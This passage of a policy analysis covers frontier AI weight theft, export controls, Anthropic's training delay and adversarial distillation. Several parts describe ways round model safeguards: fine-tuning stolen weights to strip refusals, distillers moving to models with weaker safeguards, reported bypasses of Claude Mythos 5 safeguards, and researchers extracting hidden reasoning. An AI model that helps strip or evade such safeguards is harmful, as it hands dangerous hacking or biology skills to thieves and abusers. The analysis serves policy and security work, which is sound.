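The most concrete sign of concern came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was taking without one. The company has delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model (the long first stage in which a model learns from text) from November to January.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's goals match human values. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

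It makes sense to do the security work before pretraining. Training produces weights from the first day, and developers save copies along the way in case a machine fails, so a thief doesn't have to wait for the finished model.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving over 100 more.

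The restricted clusters resemble RAND's SL4 measures, and the replacement of outside software resembles an SL5 measure. But adopting a few of these measures isn't enough to reach either level. The count of 18,000 issues is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many could have helped someone reach the weights. Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If he is right, companies that have searched less thoroughly probably have thousands of unfixed flaws, and attackers can use similar tools to look for them.

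All of this is Anthropic's own account. Amodei wants the law to provide for better evidence by having auditors test the protection of weights with simulated attacks (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees.

The delay may not be worth the lead it would lose. Amodei puts the American lead over the main Chinese developers at rarely more than six to 12 months, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of it. In the simple model of the lag, a thief's gain of 6.5 months shrinks steadily to nothing over the next 6.5 months, so it averages 3.25 months. If every leading American developer waited six weeks, the United States would lose 1.4 months of its lead over the same period, or 43 per cent of that average gain. Judged by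 the lead alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of theft by at least 43 percentage points.

The delay looks better than that because the restricted clusters will also protect later models, and because the American frontier keeps moving if some companies don't wait. The second reason is weaker now, since OpenAI's leaders wrote that same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. Anthropic also wants the time for alignment, which is a separate benefit.

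Better protection for model weights doesn't necessarily protect the methods used to develop them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so there is no single file to guard. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted environments to protect such secrets.

### The record on theft

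RAND counted one frontier model, or arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. In 2023, someone posted the weights of a Meta model online after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked through a customer with early access. Both leaks came through people who had received the weights legitimately, so neither shows that anyone broke into a developer's systems.

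There is no well-known, publicly confirmed case of a government or criminal group stealing a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. His statement covers only the reasons for the delay and does not rule out a past theft of the company's weights.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable groups often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Copying model weights also leaves the original file in place, whereas chip smuggling involves shipments and payments that investigators can trace.

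A company that discovers a theft has reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion. News of a theft could cost its shareholders a great deal. Intelligence agencies may also want to hide what they know about the thief, and a government that has stolen a model can use it without releasing it to the public.

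The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose someone puts the chance of such a theft at 20 per cent and thinks it would have had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Having heard of no theft, that person should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent. If the chance of publicity were 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to 2.4 per cent. The experts' remarks suggest that the 10 per cent figure is closer to the truth for state operations. Criminals who want to sell or publish what they take are easier to notice, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that they have not stolen a model.

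### Why chips abroad need guarding twice

American developers also use chips in other countries. To answer requests from a data centre abroad, a developer has to load the weights onto machines there, which creates another place to steal them from. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, ten sites that failed independently would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one loss. Real sites share software and procedures, so their failures would often coincide, making the chance of at least one loss somewhat lower. Sites also differ in quality, and one badly run site could account for most of the risk.

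RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The attacks it lists include extorting staff and taking over the site by military force.

Chip export controls substitute for some weight security. When the US government refuses a licence for a large data centre in a risky country, it also keeps American weights from ending up there. The more chips it lets American companies install in such countries, the more those companies need to spend on guarding their weights.

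A developer can weaken this link by keeping its best model in its home country. It can serve foreign customers over the network, with slightly slower responses, and use its overseas chips for older or smaller models. Anthropic's restricted clusters may be a step in this direction. But a company that is short of chips loses revenue if it doesn't run its most popular model on all of them.

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, could let developers rely less on the data center's operator. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 they considered it not ready for production.

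The link also doesn't apply to every overseas data centre. A site in Malaysia where a Chinese company trains its own models on rented Nvidia chips holds no American weights to steal. Where a site does serve American developers, guards, visitor logs and inventories can make it harder both to carry off chips and to reach the machines that hold the weights.

### The framework that joined the two restrictions

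In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration combined controls on chips and model weights in one rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the rule created worldwide licensing for advanced chips, updated a programme for approved data centres and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The summary in the Federal Register described the aim as secure ecosystems in which AI could spread responsibly.

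The control on weights, numbered 4E091 in the export rules, applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the earlier training example, 10,000 GB200 chips would take almost four months to perform that many. Few models would have been covered at first. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so even OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 might have fallen below the threshold. Better training methods would also have made a compute threshold less useful over time.

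The framework exempted published weights, since a licence requirement can't control a file that anyone may download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. If a Chinese developer had published a model stronger than an American company's closed one, the American company would no longer have needed a licence for its weights. The Commerce Department had thus accepted a version of the publication claim.

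Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* lists new security requirements for storing advanced chips as the third part of the framework, alongside the controls on chips and weights. Operators seeking approval for data centres abroad would have had to satisfy BIS about their security before importing large numbers of chips. In its notice, BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the data centre conditions.

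The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, just before most of it would have taken effect. BIS argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it harmed relations with dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. These objections were mostly about chips and paperwork, but the administration abandoned the control on weights too. BIS promised to formally repeal the rule and replace it, but in June 2026 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the framework as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

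Some parts of the framework mattered more to weight security than others. A licence requirement binds the company that owns the weights but doesn't stop anyone from stealing them. Without the requirement, BIS has less say over which countries American companies send their weights to, but the companies already have a strong commercial reason to choose carefully.

The security conditions would have mattered more for preventing theft, because an operator with poor site security could have lost its supply of chips. Later chip rules, including the one of November 2026, mainly concern who owns a data centre and who rents from it. Nobody knows how well the conditions would have worked, because BIS never had the chance to enforce them.

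### The directive of June 2026

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

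According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Doing so might have let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. He ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

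The directive raised the question of whether giving someone access to a model is an export. A foreign customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS's earlier opinions on remote access suggest that this is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests this, because it would be unnecessary if BIS clearly had the power to regulate remote access already.

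Mayer Brown's second objection is that export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the Commerce Department did not identify that item. The department had also never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

In the government's favour, the law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the department can require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military intelligence argument some factual basis. But that provision concerns particular countries, and the directive applied to every foreigner. The pending bill does not settle whether the department already has the power it claimed,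 because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm an agency's existing powers.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew it within weeks, so the courts may never have to decide whether using a model over a network is an export. If it were, BIS could argue that renting chips over a network is one too, and it would have less need for new legislation. The November 2026 rule partly avoids the question because it applies to the delivery and use of physical chips abroad.

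The directive did very little for weight security. It left the weights on the same servers, behind the same defences. It shut foreign employees out of the models for two weeks, which might have stopped a spy among them, but it also shut out the honest ones and did nothing about Americans who might take bribes.

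## What stolen weights are worth to a developer short of chips

A Chinese developer that stole a frontier model would have it without having to train it. Whether that would undo the chip controls depends on what the developer does next. Running a few copies takes a handful of chips, but serving a country or training a better model takes a great many.

### The claim that theft undoes the controls

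Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a rival can match trillions of dollars of investment and years of work by copying a finished model, because the model is a file. He thought that chip controls might triple what compute costs Chinese developers, but that handicap no longer matters if they can steal the finished model.

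His claim was about future models. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, just before such models began to speed up progress. China could then use copies of it to develop better models, and any American lead would vanish, even if China had been far behind.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a theft. In mid-2026, the leading Chinese developer is about six months behind a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, in less than two hours by taking a small part of the three-terabyte file from each of about 25 servers. By August, the Chinese developer is only two months behind.

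Researchers later measured a lag close to the six months the scenario gave for mid-2026, but no comparable measurement can confirm its account of the theft. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the scenario concludes that a country that wants to win the race should put enforcing the chip controls above everything else, even though the weights are stolen in the story.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with trillions of dollars overstates what a thief saves. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do that in about 19 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $93 million. The thief also avoids paying for experiments and failed runs, which may cost several times more, and newer models probably took more compute to train. But most of the trillions pay for data centres, which a thief doesn't get. According to *Computing Power and the Governance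 of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers already used most AI compute to run models rather than train them.

### How many chips it takes to run the model

Suppose the stolen model has two trillion weights and each takes up one byte, so the file is 2,000 gigabytes. The model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 and two servers have 2,256, which is enough. At $30,000 each, the 16 chips cost $480,000.

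That leaves 256 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, which is tight, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, lists V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek stores many of them in half a byte each, and vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, puts the file at about 960 gigabytes, which fits on one server of eight H200s. But the settings recommended for such a server in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* limit the model to 86,016 tokens of text at a time because memory runs out, compared with over a million on eight newer B200s. A thief would therefore want three or four H200 servers for the two-trillion-weight model.

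Once the weights are in memory, the same servers can work on many tasks at once. If each task in progress counts as one agent, the useful number is how many agents a given stock of chips can run. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports speeds for the version of Nvidia's H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. One server can write 4,670 tokens a second or read 8,450. An estimate for 100,000 chips needs some further assumptions:

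- The stolen model needs as much computation per token as V4 Pro, and the thief runs it just as efficiently.
- Each server has eight chips, and all 12,500 servers work around the clock.
- An agent reads one new token for every token it writes.
- An agent writes 20 tokens a second, or about 15 words. (In AI 2027, human thought runs at ten words a second.)

A server takes 1/4,670 of a second to write a token and 1/8,450 of a second to read one, so it can do both about 3,000 times a second. That is enough to run 150 agents, so 100,000 chips could run 1.9 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives much lower numbers.

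| Assumption | Agents on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| As listed above | 1.9 million |
| An agent reads eight new tokens for every token it writes | 540,000 |
| The model needs four times as much computation per token | 470,000 |
| The model thinks 100 times as long about each task | Work of 19,000 |

Tests on another chip suggest that the LMSYS speeds are reasonable. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip when users send eight tokens for every token they receive. If this counts tokens in both directions, as it appears to, the H20 figures imply about 970 for the same mix. The B200 should have the higher figure because it is a much faster chip, though its test also required quick replies to each user.

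On the original assumptions, a thousand agents need only seven servers. A spy agency looking for flaws in foreign software could easily get that many, and no plausible chip control would stop it. A million agents need about 53,000 chips, worth $1.6 billion. A service for 500 million people that reads 20,000 tokens a day from each person and sends 20,000 back needs about 310,000 chips on average, or twice that at busy hours if demand doubles then.

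China has enough chips for any one of these uses, since its companies reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024 alone. But most of the useful ones are presumably already in use, so a developer has to take chips from its other work to run the stolen model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that, for training, chip controls constrain a whole AI industry more than any single project. The same is true of running a stolen model, because a high-priority project will get its chips and leave fewer for the rest of the economy.

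American companies can also do far more with the same model. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad looks weaker if model weights can be stolen. A cluster just below its threshold of 758 H100s is too small for frontier training, but it could run about 14,000 agents if an H100 can run as many as an H20. A thief might not want to put stolen weights in a foreign data centre, where the operator or an intelligence agency could find them, but the threshold alone would not prevent this.

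### When thinking longer matters more than the weights

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects theft to become less valuable if developers improve their models mainly by using more compute for each answer. In his example, training compute stays at the level of GPT-5 while the compute for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for every answer, and at scale the answers would cost far more than the training.

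That example is only partly realistic. Training compute has not stopped growing, although it only tripled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 if the estimates are right. Developers also use much of the extra thinking to produce training data for the next model, so a thief who takes that model's weights gets the benefit of that compute without having to supply it.

Ord makes an exception for thieves who care about a few important tasks, such as learning how to make a chemical weapon. They can let the model think about each task for a very long time, so even weaker models may become dangerous. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a hacking agent that uses extra compute to scan many databases and try many attacks. Chip controls could limit how many targets such an agent attacks, but probably wouldn't protect any particular target.

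### Improving the model and building its successor

Someone with the weights can run the model and also train it further, for example to adapt it to Chinese military documents or remove its refusals to help with hacking. This costs little compared with training from scratch, judging by the $294,000 spent on R1's extra training. Removing the refusals matters because it could give access to some of the most dangerous skills of American models, which ordinary customers can't reach however many questions they ask.

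The thief can also use the stolen model's output to train its own models. No company can block its account, limit its questions or hide the model's reasoning. At LMSYS's speed, 8,000 H20s could generate a trillion tokens of training material in two and a half days. A developer short of chips might use this material to train a smaller model that keeps much of the stolen model's ability and needs less computing power to run. This would recover some of the scale that chip controls took away, with some loss of quality.

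The weights file reveals the model's structure but not the methods for building the next model, such as the training data, the practice tasks and the results of failed experiments. Aschenbrenner thought these methods were worth more than the weights in the near term, perhaps as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. In the lag formula with g at 13, that equals 11 to 22 months. Chinese models are only five to eight months behind, so his estimate may be too high. Otherwise, distillation and other help must be making up for most of the methods Chinese developers lack.

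A developer that steals a model's weights still needs a large training run and many experiments to build a successor, and export controls make the chips for both scarce. Starting from the stolen weights instead of random numbers saves some of the training. But if the developer wants a much bigger model, or one with a different structure, it has to repeat most of the training.

### How the stolen model ages

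The money a developer saves by stealing a model's weights shrinks quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, through better methods and cheaper computing. If training the stolen model would have cost the thief $100 million, training an equally good one would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million after two years. Chip controls slow this decline somewhat for Chinese developers, because those developers benefit less from cheaper chips.

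The time saved also shrinks. The table uses two lags from the simple model, today's 6.5 months and the 16.25 months that would follow from tighter chip controls and an end to distillation. It shows the lag of a developer that always uses the better of its own newest model and the stolen one. It assumes the thief takes the best American model each time and can use it immediately.

| Months after the first theft | One theft, lag otherwise 6.5 | One theft, lag otherwise 16.25 | A theft every six months |
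|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 15 | 6.5 | 15 | 3 |
| 18 | 6.5 | 16.25 | 0 |
| Average over 18 months | 5.3 | 8.9 | 3 |

Under today's conditions, a single theft lowers the thief's average lag over 18 months by 1.2 months. If the other restrictions worked well, it would lower that average by more than seven months. In either case, a thief that stole weights every six months would be three months behind on average.

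These figures depend heavily on how fast the thief can put the model to use. In AI 2027, the Chinese developer scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and a model written for Google's own chips might take even longer to adapt to Nvidia's or Huawei's. If setting up the model took two months, a single theft under today's conditions would lose about half its benefit. But if further training improved the stolen model by the equivalent of three months of frontier progress, it would stay ahead of the thief's own models for 9.5 months instead of 6.5.

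A second theft may be harder than the first. The spies in AI 2027 believe they will get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and strengthen its defences. Chinese leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to steal by then. In the simple model they gain nothing by waiting, because a theft always lets them catch up with the frontier and the benefit always fades at the same rate. Waiting makes sense only if a later model will be unusually valuable, for instance because it can do AI research.

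The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes theft as one part of a longer Chinese strategy. According to the post, smuggled chips and stolen technology together keep China one to two years behind instead of four to five, while it takes a decade to build up its own chip production. The measured lag is now shorter than either figure. But if the post describes the strategy correctly, theft is meant to give China time to develop its chipmaking, and controls on chipmaking tools determine how much time that takes.

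### If the thief publishes the weights

A thief could also put the file online. American chip controls cover China and some other countries, but companies and individuals in most of the world can rent advanced chips freely. Eight of Nvidia's B300s have enough memory for the two-terabyte model. The rent reported in late November 2026 was $7.19 an hour for each chip, so all eight would cost less than $60 an hour, which criminal groups could afford.

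Aschenbrenner warned that weak security would spread the most powerful models to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. In the AI 2027 scenario, Russian spies routinely steal methods from American companies, but Russia gets little use from them because it has no serious AI project of its own. Using finished weights doesn't require such a project. The scenario also includes a smaller OpenBrain model that could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. The model is safe enough on OpenBrain's servers because its safeguards hold there, but the government fears that terrorists who obtained the weights could destroy civilisation.

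Nobody can recall stolen weights once they are published. The company that owned them could ask websites to take them down, and most businesses in America and Europe would avoid a model that could get them sued. This would protect some of the company's sales but would hardly affect criminals or hostile governments.

A government that stole a model would have good reasons not to publish it. Publication would confirm the theft, give up an exclusive advantage and make the model available to that government's enemies. It would also prevent the government from stealing from the same company again by the same route. A government might still publish a model to ruin an American company's business. The lost sales would leave the company less money for chips, which would later hurt the American lead. Criminals and activists have fewer reasons to hold back. Both leaks that RAND counted in 2024 became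 public, although neither was the work of a state.

Controls on chip sales to China limit how many copies of a published model Chinese companies can run, but they can't limit what people elsewhere do with it.

### When the stolen model can do AI research

A stolen model that can do AI research may hold its value longer, because the thief can use copies of it to develop a better one. More chips and better weights then each make the other more valuable to the thief.

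In the AI 2027 scenario, stealing Agent-1 would have raised the speed of Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. By August 2027, after the theft of Agent-2, Chinese researchers improve their methods ten times as fast as people could alone. For OpenBrain, which has newer models and twice the compute, the figure is 25 times. AI 2027 puts the Chinese developer's overall pace at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because the Chinese developer has fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the story, China steals both weights and methods but never fully closes the gap.

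China's lag falls from six months to two, but this makes the theft look more successful than it was, because China ends up further behind when the lag is measured in research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's research on methods runs at 1.5 times the normal speed, so a six-month lag equals about nine months of ordinary research. By summer 2027 it runs at 10 to 25 times the normal speed, so a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months.

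Chips matter so much in the scenario because experiments need more of them than the automated researchers do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of its best model, at 50 times the speed of human thought, and 35 per cent for experiments. A thief short of chips could therefore have plenty of automated researchers and still be unable to test most of their ideas.

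The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold if compute stayed the same. If that relationship holds at every scale, each doubling of the number of researchers makes research about 38 per cent faster. A thief running a sixteenth as many copies of the model as the owner would then work at a little over a quarter of the owner's speed. If the owner's research ran at 25 times the normal speed, the thief's would run at about seven times, or somewhat less because its experiments would be smaller.

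On these numbers, in the month after the theft the owner would do 25 months of ordinary research and the thief about seven. The owner's lead would be growing quickly, but the thief would be moving about seven times as fast as it could without the stolen model, and might soon reach capabilities that the US government had hoped to keep from it for years.

Aschenbrenner anticipated the reply that the United States would stay ahead even after a theft. He argued that China could build data centres faster, because it adds power plants more easily, and that it might take fewer precautions. The point about data centres is an argument for chip controls, since a data centre is useless without chips. His stronger argument is that a lead of one or two years would give American developers time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force them to rush. A theft that shortened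 the lead could therefore do great harm even if the United States won the race.

All this depends on when AI can automate most AI research, and on how much faster research then becomes. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter post, rejects the assumption that a window of about two years will decide the competition, and notes that Amodei's predicted date for transformative AI has already slipped. In July 2025, the AI Futures Project also pushed its own forecast back by about a year and a half. It accepts that if the acceleration comes only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, because by then it could be making large numbers of its own chips. Ord adds that the first models able to do a researcher's job may be very expensive to run. In that case, a thief short of chips could run only a few copies at first.

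### Which goals a theft defeats

Theft defeats chip controls most completely when the controls are meant to deny China a particular capability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. China could run the stolen model on a few servers, and tightening the controls later could not take the capability away. The controls help only before the theft, by preventing China from training such a model itself.

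A theft does less damage to a moving lead, such as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants the United States to secure. One theft would erase a 24-month lead at first, but the lead would recover fully in two years if American developers kept improving their models and the thief couldn't steal the new ones. If the thief could steal each new model, chip controls would do almost nothing for the lead.

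Of the goals of export controls, limiting how much China can do with AI is the one that theft would undermine least. Stealing better weights would make every Chinese chip more productive, which may matter a great deal if the stolen model can do work that Chinese models can't. But theft wouldn't add any chips, so American developers could still run far more copies of the same model, even if China stole every new version.

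## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A developer can gain a rival model's skills without stealing its weights by training its own model on the rival model's answers, a technique called distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of American AI developers, separates authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind, which uses the same technique without the owner's permission.

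### From questions to a trained student

The developer starts with its own model (the student), which it has already trained to predict text from the internet. It picks a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the teacher's answers, as much of the reasoning as it can get, and the actions the teacher took, such as opening a file or running a test. After discarding the failed attempts, the developer trains the student to predict the saved text token by token, the same way the student learned from internet text.

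CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes two further uses for the teacher. The teacher can clean other training data by finding duplicates and faulty reasoning, and it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. It takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has converted a whole program into another programming language without breaking anything, but simpler grading, such as checking a sum, doesn't require one.

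Copying a solution takes less compute than finding it through reinforcement learning, because most attempts in reinforcement learning fail. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, its developer has to run about a thousand tries to get one success, and the reward doesn't identify which steps mattered. A worked solution from a teacher model gives the student model a success immediately and a training signal at every token. According to an Economist article that Hindustan Times reprinted, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation therefore shortens the part of training that now uses the most compute.

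Alibaba measured the saving within its own family of models in its 2025 technical report on Qwen3. A small model scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics contest after copying a larger model's finished answers. The score rose to 74.4 per cent when the small model attempted problems itself and the larger one corrected it. This second method took about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning. But Alibaba could see the probability that its larger model gave to each token. Outsiders distilling a closed American model usually can't, and have to work from its text or from grades.

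An article in Hindustan Times gives a second example, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its strongest model had written. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The figures come from a study published in July in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so this was authorised distillation. The small model also started out weak, and a large model that already scores close to its teacher has less to gain. According to the article, matching a frontier model takes far more data.

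### What a student does not learn

The student gets examples of the teacher's behaviour, but not the teacher's training data, its practice tasks or the computing systems its developer built to train it. Some Chinese researchers expect these systems to matter a great deal if AI models begin to build their own successors.

More answers don't always help, either. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student unexpectedly worse. Using them well is itself a research problem, so two developers with the same answers may build very different models.

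Distillation also fails to copy most safeguards. An American developer trains its model to refuse certain requests and uses separate filters to screen requests and answers, and a student that learns from helpful answers picks up neither. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

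Refusals still hinder distillation, but one company's safeguards can send a distiller to a competitor with weaker ones. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because it judged their safeguards weaker. A US government centre later assessed GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai was developing, as the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

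### Why neither restriction stops it

Weight security doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller never touches the weights file. Limits on outgoing data don't help either, because the distiller's answers leave the data centre in the same way as every other customer's. CNAS reports Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A data centre that sends its customers 100 million tokens a second produces 400 billion in little more than an hour, so a limit strict enough to stop the copying would also prevent normal service to customers.

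Training on that much output takes few chips. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so one pass over 400 billion tokens with a model of that design needs about 9 × 10²² operations, less than 3 per cent of what V3's own training took. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s could finish that pass in three and a half days. That is about as many chips as a data centre abroad can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

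CNAS argues that distillation also saves Chinese developers compute, because American chips generate the answers. This saving is probably small, since 8,000 H20s could generate a trillion tokens in two and a half days at the speeds given earlier for running a stolen model. Chinese developers have enough chips to generate the answers themselves, but they lack a good enough model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for export controls. The compute figures partly support this. A student model must already be capable before it can use the answers, and pretraining one like V3 takes about 37 times as much compute as the copying. Further reinforcement learning also takes chips. Export controls therefore limit pretraining and reinforcement learning but hardly limit the copying.

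### What the American companies report

In its February disclosure, Anthropic named three companies that it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

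CNAS compares these volumes with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. It claims that even a third of the February total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but on Lambert's estimate a third would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is one order of magnitude at most. On the same estimate, DeepSeek's actual share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The February figures are therefore much better evidence that MiniMax relied on Claude than that DeepSeek did. DeepSeek may have relied more on other models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect outputs from OpenAI's models.

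In September, Anthropic reported far larger numbers for five companies. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of days. For Alibaba and Moonshot, they assume that the campaigns ran from the start of May to the end of July.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
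| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, but many may never have become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these conversations for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. But Anthropic also says transcripts of Claude's reasoning went into three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

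OpenAI described a campaign that peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. OpenAI's request count is much smaller than Anthropic's partly because it includes only one kind of request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI did not claim that all the attempts succeeded.

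Outside researchers confirmed in early July that the method could work when they got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out reasoning that the companies had meant to hide. Their tests do not show who exploited this weakness.

### Denials and interests

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. The campaign OpenAI described peaked late in the month Moonshot released K3, so it can't have contributed much to the model. But Anthropic's September count of Moonshot's exchanges starts in May, and its February disclosure covers earlier ones. Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on a later accusation.

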